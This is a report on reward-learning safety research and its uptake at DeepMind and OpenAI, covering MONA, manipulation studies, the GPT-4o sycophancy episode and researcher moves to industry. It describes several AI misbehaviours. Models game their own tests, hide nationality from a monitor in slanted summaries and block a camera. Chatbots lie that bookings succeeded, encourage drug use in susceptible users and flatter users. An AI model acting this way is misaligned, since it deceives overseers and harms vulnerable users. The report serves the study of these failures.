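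The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code. For example, thorough tests might earn a grade of 0.9 with code that passes 60% of them, while trivial tests might earn 0.8 with code that passes them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the weighted grade to the code's score, so it favours the trivial tests (0.08 + 1 = 1.08) over the thorough ones (0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69). MONA trains the test-writing step on the weighted grade alone, so it favours the thorough tests (0.09) over the trivial ones (0.08).

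Farquhar and colleagues trained a model on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500, repeating the training ten times with MONA and ten times with the ordinary method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version typically wrote the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary version on the tests it had written, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

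The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much. The experiment therefore tests what each kind of training encourages, not how often Gemini cheats.

Daniel Filan, a former student of Russell's, raised a different doubt when he interviewed David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. A grader that scored only correctness would rate trivial tests as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would then give the model no reason to avoid them (Filan, 2025). Lindner thought the grader probably had a slight bias towards more comprehensive tests, and said his team hadn't tried the experiment without it. He considered the bias realistic because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests strange. The same grader scored the ordinary version, which still cheated, so the bias can't explain the whole difference. But MONA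 does rely on a hack looking at least slightly worse to the grader than honest work.

### Approval that depends on results

If an overseer waits to see whether an action works before judging it, the system again has a reason to plan hacks. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with made-up loan applications. The model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

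With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model got a nearly perfect score without triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA version reached about 70%, the best possible result without using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on whether the copy made the right decision. The hidden signals came back, because slanted summaries helped the copy decide correctly.

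The monitor mattered less than the researchers had expected. In one run they accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary version still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

A third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4×4 grid to allow longer plans. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and earn almost 2 points. By the designers' real standard, the second box cancels the point gained for the first, so the total is slightly below zero.

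The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents trained to plan further ahead learned to block the camera. An agent that had started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so after training with MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent did the task less reliably unless they let it plan further ahead. But even with large errors, they found a planning distance at which it performed well and didn't block the camera.

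The overseer in this experiment was unusually good, because the researchers calculated her approval from the best possible behaviour under the real standard. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses the public code and PPO to confirm the contrast between MONA and ordinary training, and starts to explore approval from a learned model. A company would need to know whether learned approval works before using MONA, since nobody can calculate perfect approval for a real task. But the replication covers only the simplest of the three experiments, so the results with language models still need an independent check.

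### What MONA costs, and how it could fail

Training with MONA almost always lowers the score on the given reward, because MONA doesn't try to maximise the total. The system may still do the real task better if the reward is faulty, as it did in the coding experiment, but MONA can only make it perform worse if the reward is right. In Go, for example, winning is perfectly defined, but an overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, Move 37, because it looked like a mistake to top players at first.

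Filan thinks this example makes the drawback look larger than it is, since commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to find out how far it could surpass her. It could in principle surpass her because recognising a good move is easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. If the approval for each action equals the score an expert would go on to get after it, a system trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as the expert and may do better.

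Farquhar, Lindner and Shah didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. When a reader of their blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, Shah replied that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time, so a developer probably wouldn't want to use it. He and his co-authors expected that judgement to change as systems became more capable.

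MONA does not address single-step hacks. The model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and only the length penalty discouraged this. Lindner argues that the remaining problem is easier because a system has fewer ways to fool people in one step than in ten.

Richard Ngo had made a more basic objection to this kind of training in 2020. An overseer judges an action by imagining what will follow, and imagined consequences can fool her just as real ones can. Suppose an AI system writes the opening of a book, and she can tell that the book will sell but not that it will turn into propaganda. She will approve the opening, and the system will learn to write more like it. Filan argued that the risk is greatest when an overseer can predict a good result but can't see the bad route to it. Lindner thought this less likely than the overseer foreseeing both or neither, but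 agreed that it could happen if the approval came from a prediction market, where traders might bet on a high score without caring how the system got it.

MONA only partly counts as an idea carried from a university to a company. Shah worked on faulty rewards at both Berkeley and DeepMind, but he joined DeepMind before ChatGPT was released, and MONA doesn't extend his Berkeley work. Inverse reward design makes a machine unsure about its reward, whereas MONA limits how far ahead rewards count in training. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA's use of approval draws on proposals by Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 RLHF paper. The closest university precedent is the work of Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in Texas, who built TAMER and were studying short-sighted learning from human feedback by 2012. The MONA paper cites their work as complementary and thanks Knox and Dragan for comments on drafts.

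### What DeepMind's wider plan keeps

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how DeepMind aims to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. At least four of its 30 authors, Shah, Dragan, Alex Turner and Scott Emmons, had been at CHAI. The paper describes its approach as exploratory, so it is better evidence of what DeepMind intends than of how the company trains Gemini.

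Their first defence against misalignment is to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals. The first part of this is good oversight, meaning reliable judgements of what the model does, and the second is using those judgements to improve it. Reward learning began with the same need for a trustworthy training signal. The third part is working out which situations need oversight for the model to behave well everywhere, which is close to Alice's problem with lava. They also list uncertainty estimates among the techniques that could strengthen the other measures. Unlike early reward-learning researchers, they expect AI systems to help with the judging, because people may not be able to supervise a system more capable than themselves.

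The second defence assumes that training has failed. It comes mostly from computer security and treats the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model on a monitor's verdicts could teach it to hide bad behaviour. DeepMind had already seen a model hide its use of nationality in the loan experiment, although the reversed sign makes it unclear how much the monitor contributed to this.

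Their definition of misalignment also leaves out part of what the Berkeley researchers worried about. It covers harm that an AI system causes knowingly, in a broad sense of "knowingly". If a robot drove into lava because nobody had told it lava was bad, that would probably count as a mistake, a separate category they set aside. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to prevent most severe harm from mistakes. Inverse reward design, however, was meant for the cases a designer doesn't think to test.

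Time is another reason to prefer other methods to inverse reward design. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they focus on measures that developers can quickly add to existing training. They accept that some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that those approaches will be ready in time. Inverse reward design would need a lot of work before it could handle a large language model, because the 2017 version had to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considered.

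## Which ideas about unreliable human feedback reached company safety teams?

The two researchers who led a 2024 study on how chatbots can learn to manipulate their users now work at OpenAI, where they test models before release. No other route from university research on unreliable feedback to a company safety team is as well documented. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The flattery came partly from training the model on users' ratings, but OpenAI's accounts of the episode cite no academic work. OpenAI also tells its models to ask clarifying questions, as a machine in an assistance game would, but this resemblance doesn't show that the research influenced OpenAI.

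### Every kind of feedback as a choice

A person can guide a robot by showing it what to do, comparing two of its attempts, pushing its arm or switching it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as noisy choices from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that she preferred it to stop.

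Their formula gives the probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ she could have chosen, and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. r scores robot behaviour, not buttons or sentences, so ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. For example, pressing the off switch becomes staying in the same place for the rest of the task. When she compares two attempts and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

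Suppose a robot knows that its owner minds it driving straight across her rug, but not whether she also minds it clipping the edge. It shows her a route around the rug and a route straight across, and she picks the route around. She would be equally likely to pick that route whether or not she minds the robot clipping the edge, so the robot can't learn which is true from her choice.

If the robot instead sets off across the rug and she pushes it all the way round the rug, it learns more, because she could have pushed it less and let it clip the edge. Suppose a route she minds is worth −2, any other route is worth 0, and β is 1. She can send the robot round, over the edge or straight across. If she minds only the route straight across, the chance she pushes it all the way round is 1/(1 + 1 + e^−2), or 47%. If she minds the edge too, the chance is 1/(1 + 2e^−2), or 79%. A robot that started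 at 50% for each explanation would now be 63% sure she minds the edge.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a robot on a small grid. A comparison rules out reward functions that favour going on the rug, and a correction also rules out those that favour getting it dirty. Every option in both cases ends at the robot's goal, so neither shows whether the person wants the robot to get there. A demonstration does show this, because the person giving it could have gone somewhere else.

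But the robot has to guess which options the person considered. If it never occurred to her that a smaller push would be enough, the robot infers too much from a big one. Jeon and colleagues also warned that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

The scheme's treatment of praise is the part most relevant to chatbots. Earlier studies had found that people reward a robot for doing better than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treated praise as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected. A thumbs-up from someone with low expectations is therefore weak evidence that an answer was good. The formula also assumes that a person's preferences stay the same while the machine learns them, an assumption that Dragan and other Berkeley researchers later questioned.

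### Whose preferences count if an AI system can change them?

Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't clear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her new one. The question is even harder if the assistant had eased her worries about her health because that made her easier to satisfy.

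In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues use the example of Alice to show what goes wrong when developers assume that a person has one fixed reward function. They instead add the person's state of mind, θ, to the usual reinforcement learning model. θ covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines how she scores each step. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so it can earn a high score by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants.

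In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each one after that at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the value of showing him three in a row depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose preferences count | Three conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
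| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

Using Bob's starting preferences gives the answer most people would want, but only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had been a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would require the system to keep him one and to win him back if he changed his mind. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, and so pushes him into a life he turns out to dislike.

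Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules. One used the preferences a user would have had without the system, so the system could never help the user form better ones. Another let the system satisfy the user's preferences at each moment as long as it didn't change them, but in most of their examples the only option left was to do nothing. A system that looks just one step ahead can't carry out slow manipulation, but it may still choose clickbait because the reward is immediate. Developers could also declare one set of preferences correct, but then they would have to defend their choice.

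Under the last rule, which the researchers proposed themselves, a system is acceptable only if every version of Bob is at least as well off with it as without it. In Bob's case, only a system that does nothing meets that condition. Every rule therefore either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be much use.

These toy examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. A cleverer formula probably wouldn't solve the problem, because welcome and unwelcome influence can produce the same scores. A child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones could score them just as Bob scores conspiracy theories, yet few people would want her teacher to stop. Somebody therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

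Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is close to using the preferences a person ends up with, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. But they also list RLHF under the rule that looks only one step ahead, so the match is only approximate.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users to test whether the chatbots would learn to influence people in this way (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Companies have good reasons to train on real users' ratings, which are free and reflect customers' satisfaction.

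The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In most of the experiments, the same model also simulated the users. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so they couldn't use RLHF's usual comparisons between answers. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from separate examples of good and bad answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then had the new version talk to users again.

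Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user was keen on the idea. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) gave the example of Pedro, a user whose methamphetamine addiction is recorded in the assistant's memory.

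At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad advice, which isn't realistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues then made most of them reward sound advice and kept a minority who still rewarded bad advice. Background notes about this minority hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the notes described the two groups differently without hinting at gullibility.

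Two remedies gave disappointing results. The first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. They did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. It might ask, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which a filter is less likely to flag as harmful.

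Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often failed to detect how training had changed the chatbots. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as it had before training. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason in private before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even if it had to misread the user's situation to do so.

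The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers accept that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic, but argue that only a small minority of real people would need to react this way for the problem to arise. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but all these models are weak by 2026 standards. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and others, in which RLHF taught models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. Evidence from a product that millions of people used came a few months later.

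### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which score qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI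 had no evidence that it generally did.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It therefore relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it.

This resembles what Williams and colleagues had described five months earlier, but they rewarded their chatbot for users' ratings alone, while OpenAI used ratings as one signal among many. GPT-4o's flattery was also widespread, so people noticed it within days. A model that misled only the most susceptible 2% of users might have gone undetected for much longer. Nobody knows the real share, but 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would have been 10 million people.

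OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the full one, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. According to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, this could help or backfire. Over a longer period, flattery may lose its appeal as users stop trusting it, much as they tire of clickbait. But a system also has more time to benefit from changing people. Bob's conspiracy theories, for example, only benefit the system from the third one onwards. A user who depends on flattery might also report great satisfaction for years.

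### Did the research influence OpenAI's response?

OpenAI doesn't name a researcher or cite a study in either of its accounts. It says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was already researching emotional reliance. Researchers at Anthropic had published work on sycophancy in 2022 and 2023, so OpenAI didn't need researchers at Berkeley to alert it to the problem.

Carroll probably hadn't joined OpenAI by then. An undated copy of his website describes him as a fifth-year doctoral student and doesn't mention the company. He started at Berkeley in 2020, so his fifth year would have included April 2025. The MATS page *Micah Carroll* now lists him on OpenAI's safety team, on leave from his PhD.

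By June 2026, he and Marcus Williams were both at OpenAI and had helped develop a new way to test models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and have an unreleased model rewrite the last reply. An AI grader then counts how often the new replies break the rules, to forecast how the model will behave after release. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has already used what it learned in release decisions.

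The method addresses a problem that Williams and Carroll encountered in 2024. Standard tests missed the manipulation, probably because they didn't include the kinds of conversation that triggered it. Williams, Carroll and their colleagues recommended inspecting conversations like those used in training. A large sample of real conversations should include some with vulnerable users. But the 2026 paper cites neither the manipulation study nor the work on changing preferences. Its stated aims are to cover more situations, estimate how common each fault is and prevent models from recognising that they are being tested.

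This case meets part of the test for a carried idea, because the same people worked in both places and the use is documented. It lacks a citation, and whether the method plainly extends the earlier work is a matter of judgement. The evidence for influence on the 2025 response is much weaker, because the only link is that the problems are similar. Dragan is an author of all three university papers, but there is no clear record that her teams at Google DeepMind have used them either.

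In the 2026 results, GPT-5.4 made deceptive claims about its tools, similar to the booking chatbot's, in about 207 of every 100,000 replies. That was up from 65 for GPT-5.2 and close to the forecast of 198. Replies that broke the rules on emotional reliance rose from about 13 to 32 per 100,000, against a forecast of 11. These counts depend on AI graders and don't show whether training on users' ratings caused the behaviour. Sycophancy isn't one of the 20 categories, so the counts also can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the fault it found in 2025, for which it had promised separate tests.

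OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The method also rewrites only one reply per conversation, so it could miss a model that gradually changes what a user wants. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

### Do chatbots stay uncertain and ask?

Jeon and colleagues hoped that machines would remain uncertain about their reward and use different kinds of feedback to improve their estimate of it. In an assistance game, this uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions.

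OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a simpler rule. The first edition, published in May 2024, told models to ask a clarifying question when a request was markedly unclear and the user was there to answer. People who serve customers commonly do the same, so OpenAI could easily have written this rule without knowing about assistance games.

The training OpenAI described in 2025 is further from the theory. Jeon and colleagues also wanted to combine several kinds of feedback, but they treated each one as evidence about a single hidden reward, with its own β for how reliable it is. OpenAI weights its reward signals and trains the model to score well on them. It doesn't describe modeling why users click thumbs-up. A low β for users' ratings might have limited the damage in April 2025, but it wouldn't have removed the cause, because β describes random mistakes,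 not a consistent bias like a liking for flattery.

The faults OpenAI counts include concealing uncertainty. GPT-5.4 did this in about 247 of every 100,000 replies, almost the same rate as GPT-5.2. The category appears beside fabricated facts, so it presumably covers doubt about whether an answer is true, not about what the user wants.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several default personalities and give feedback during a conversation. This gives users more say, but it doesn't solve Alice's problem, because a user who chooses a personality today may regret it later.

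A chatbot may ask a question without being unsure of anything. In the 2024 booking task, one way the chatbot learned to hide a failed booking was to act as if it had never tried and ask the user for more information.

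## What do these researchers publish and influence once inside a company?

AI researchers who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 later published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who moved to another university. It is too early to tell whether the reward-learning researchers who moved after 2022 will do the same. Dragan still publishes with Berkeley students, and Micah Carroll and Marcus Williams have published a new safety test while at OpenAI. People in such jobs can change how a company tests its models, but there is little sign that they affect which customers it accepts.

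### How much less do they publish?

The 65% figure comes from the Becker Friedman Institute working paper by Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag on 42,000 AI researchers. They matched published researchers to US census records of their employers and earnings from 2001 to 2021. These records still cover researchers who stop publishing, who drop out of studies that rely on publications alone.

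The economists estimated the effect of a move by following people from three years before a job change to three years after it. They compared those who left for industry with those who moved between universities, because people who change jobs may differ from people who stay. They also matched the two groups on age, field and year. Before the move, both groups' output of papers had been growing or shrinking at a similar rate, which makes the comparison more convincing.

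Suppose two researchers each publish four papers a year, then one joins a company and the other moves to another university. If the one at the university publishes five papers in the third year after the move, the estimate implies that the one at the company publishes about 1.8.

The paper gives slightly different figures for the same results in different places. The table compares them with the underlying estimates.

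| Result | Figures in the paper | What the estimates give |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 65%, 64% and "approximately 63%" fewer | exp(−1.04) − 1, or 65% fewer |
| Patents a year | 530% more, and "nearly sixfold" | exp(1.84) − 1, or 530% more, which is 6.3 times as many |
| Earnings | 63% higher | exp(0.49) − 1, or 63% higher |
| Pay gap at the top | $294,000 in 2001, $1.5 million in 2021 | $1.94 million − $392,000, or about $1.55 million in 2021 |

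The differences are small. The pay gap, in 2015 dollars, compares people at the 99th percentile, the bottom edge of the top 1%. It excludes unexercised stock options and predates the pay offers of the past few years.

The rise in patents is large partly because it starts from a low base. Moving to industry raises a researcher's chance of getting any patent in a given year by only six percentage points. The economists call this a 1.5-fold increase, which could mean a rise from 4% to 10% or from 12% to 18%. Either way, more than four in five of these researchers would get no patent in a typical year.

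Most of them also keep publishing. The chance of publishing at least one paper in a year falls by 30 percentage points, or a third, which implies a drop from roughly 90% to 60%.

The paper is also the source of the finding that about 70% of those who left were still in industry within five years.

### Do safety researchers fit the pattern?

Reward-learning researchers may not be typical of the people in these data. The economists count someone as an AI researcher if the most common subject label on her papers is one of seven, including machine learning and computer vision. Robotics isn't on the list, so the data could miss some researchers in human-robot interaction.

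"Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, banks and presumably safety non-profits such as METR. The average could therefore be quite different from the figure for frontier developers.

It's unclear whether the data would count a professor on leave as having left the university. The paper's introduction refers to permanent moves, but its appendix defines a move as a change of main employer from one year to the next. By that definition, Dragan would count as having left if Google pays her more than Berkeley does. Her earlier consulting for Waymo probably wouldn't appear, because the records leave out most consulting income.

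Companies also tend to hire people with unusually successful careers. In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which the most-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Carroll, who joined OpenAI while on leave from his doctorate, is closer to that profile than Dragan or Sadigh, who were established professors.

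### What have the movers published?

Dragan was at DeepMind by August 2024, and her papers since then include the 2024 study of manipulative chatbots and the AssistanceZero paper. She wrote both with students or other university researchers, and they continue her earlier work on how machines learn from people. She and 29 others also wrote DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which covers a much wider range of subjects, including computer security.

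Dragan has kept publishing, but these papers can't show whether she will publish much less in the long run. Some of the student work began before her move. The economists measured the 65% drop in the third year after a move, and Dragan's third year may not end until the summer of 2027.

Sadigh isn't a confirmed company employee, and the available paper counts cover her whole Stanford group. The group's website lists 32 papers for 2023, 30 for 2024, 19 for 2025 and about 12 for the first seven months of 2026. The 2025 count is more than a third below the 2023–24 average. Her leave began only in June 2025, when many of that year's papers would have been finished or nearly finished, so it probably explains little of that fall. It could have contributed to the low count for 2026.

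The data and models Carroll and Williams use have changed more than the subject they study. Other researchers could repeat their 2024 manipulation study on their own computers, but nobody outside OpenAI has the real conversations and unreleased models needed to repeat their 2026 test in full.

Outsiders have also repeated only the simplest experiment on MONA, DeepMind's training method against reward hacking.

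These are only a few people, and they chose when to move. Their records can't show how much they would have published if they had stayed at a university.

### How does safety work get into Gemini?

Rohin Shah, who joined DeepMind before this wave of moves, has described in detail how the company adopts safety research. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that the main difficulty is getting a single set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to meet about a hundred requirements at once. Google needs Gemini to follow instructions, run quickly and speak several languages, for example, and a change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else.

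Safety teams have many more ideas than the company can use. Shah thinks that DeepMind cares about safety, but that outsiders will predict its behaviour better if they assume it is "apathetic", meaning that a busy company won't work out for itself how to use a promising paper. Researchers who want it to adopt their idea should spell out what the company needs to do and why this won't harm anything else.

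MONA would have trouble meeting that standard because it almost always lowers the model's score on its training reward. A team that wanted to use it would have to convince colleagues that the model had been earning the lost points by reward hacking, not by useful work.

The filters around a model are easier to change than the model itself. DeepMind can aim a filter at particular prompts or problems and update it after release, but can't use it to train a model to learn what its user wants. Reward learning mostly has to work through training, so its researchers have to compete for influence over the model, the hardest part of the system to change.

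These constraints also affect whom DeepMind hires. Shah said that over the previous year or two his team had come to need more people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and "write a cool research paper about it". This could reduce the number of papers even if the company kept nothing secret, because a good engineer may spend a year making Gemini safer and have nothing to publish.

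Shah is sceptical of safety researchers' emphasis on testing before release. He expects models' abilities to improve fairly smoothly, so a new version is unlikely to be far more capable than the company predicted. But its tendency to misbehave can change a lot with small changes in training. DeepMind therefore checks for present-day harms before every launch, such as whether the model will incite violence, and Shah said the company wouldn't launch a model if the results were bad enough. The test Carroll and Williams developed at OpenAI measures the same kind of tendency.

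When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to DeepMind, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but Redwood offered a way to evaluate the monitoring, with a distinction between trusted and untrusted models. Shah expects that, in the medium term, DeepMind will rely mainly on this kind of work to argue that misalignment won't make its internal use of Gemini dangerous.

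### Did Google's reorganisation change Dragan's job?

Google reorganised its AI division in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, became its senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to a Financial Times report cited in insider.gr's *Google*, the changes were meant to turn DeepMind's culture of scientific research into a product business.

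News emerged later that month that Google would also move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the team was to leave DeepMind in early September for the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

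The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. Google's Helen King said the team would keep its staff, computing power and access to models, and would continue to publish outside the company.

There is no evidence that Google changed what Dragan's teams work on. She heads safety and alignment, and the reports describe the group that moved as the responsibility team. The two groups' work overlaps because her teams also prepare for catastrophic risks. Her teams may therefore now depend on risk assessments from another division.

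It's hard to say whether that makes the assessments better or worse. Assessors outside DeepMind no longer report to the people who build Gemini and want to release it. But they now work alongside people whose job is to present Google favourably to governments, and those colleagues may not welcome an alarming report. King's assurances will be easier to judge once the team has assessed a few more models.

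### The case for moving

Shah argues that company safety teams probably have the most influence on the technical work that makes AI systems safe. Companies decide how to train their models, and their staff can study a new model before the public sees it. An employee can also argue for using a good method in the next release, whereas a professor who publishes one might wait years for a company to try it.

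The OpenAI test supports this argument, since Williams and Carroll couldn't have run it at a university and OpenAI says it has used the lessons in release decisions. It isn't publicly known whether the test ever stopped or delayed a release, or whether OpenAI would have built something similar without the two researchers.

Redwood's influence on DeepMind suggests that researchers can affect what a company does without joining it. Redwood is an independent organisation, and its work succeeded partly because it fitted something DeepMind already meant to do. Researchers with a less convenient idea may need someone inside the company to argue for it. Even that isn't always enough. MONA's designers worked at DeepMind and still advised against using it on the models of the time.

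Researchers inside these companies had the least influence over who could use the models. Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind over a Pentagon contract he had spent months trying to prevent. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee how the military used the AI. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed.

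Turner also got about 250 colleagues to sign a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that Dean used his position to try to stop Google's own deal. This is Turner's account, and he couldn't see every conversation among Google's leaders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to Google's, while Anthropic refused and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

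In a post that Fortune quotes, Turner said Google had agreed in this contract to modify its safety filters at the government's request and couldn't veto how the government used its AI. Shah says filters are the safeguard that a safety team can change most easily.

Shah and Turner also disagree about promises. Shah doesn't want companies to commit to particular safety measures, because the best measures change. For example, two or three years before the interview, some researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so the models could help with alignment research. Now many would rather leave that writing out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards.

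That is a good reason not to fix a training method in advance, but a weaker reason to avoid a promise about autonomous weapons, because new research on training is unlikely to change whether a company should help build them. Turner wanted Google to keep such a promise under political pressure.

### The case against moving

Chandar and Frazier, who turned down the AI labs, worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern those labs. Chesterman and Loy add in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce results from private models. They want universities to judge the quality of research, keep track of where knowledge comes from and act as a counterweight to private interests, rather than try to match the companies' models.

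A company can also publish findings that make its own product look bad, as OpenAI did when it reported a rise in GPT-5.4's deceptive claims about its tools. But outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's choice of conversations and its AI grader, and they don't know what else the company found.

The claim that companies keep important safety results private is hard to test for the same reason. Published papers can show that a company shares some of its work, but not how much it holds back. The 65% drop doesn't settle this either, because researchers may publish less when they have more engineering to do or when nobody rewards them for papers.

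Employers may favour research topics that help their next product. The Becker Friedman Institute paper suggests that universities are well placed to do long-term work on alignment and safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons. It also cites a 2025 study by Roman Jurowetzki and others, who found that researchers produce less novel work after moving to industry. According to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026), science seems to be a lower priority at DeepMind than it was before ChatGPT.

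DeepMind's 2025 safety plan partly supports this. Shah and his co-authors preferred quick methods, which works against slow projects like inverse reward design, but the reason they gave was urgency, not business. AssistanceZero is a counterexample, because Dragan continued to work on assistance games with Berkeley students after she joined DeepMind, even though no company is known to use them. Her university post may have made that possible, so a researcher who gave up such a post might have less freedom.

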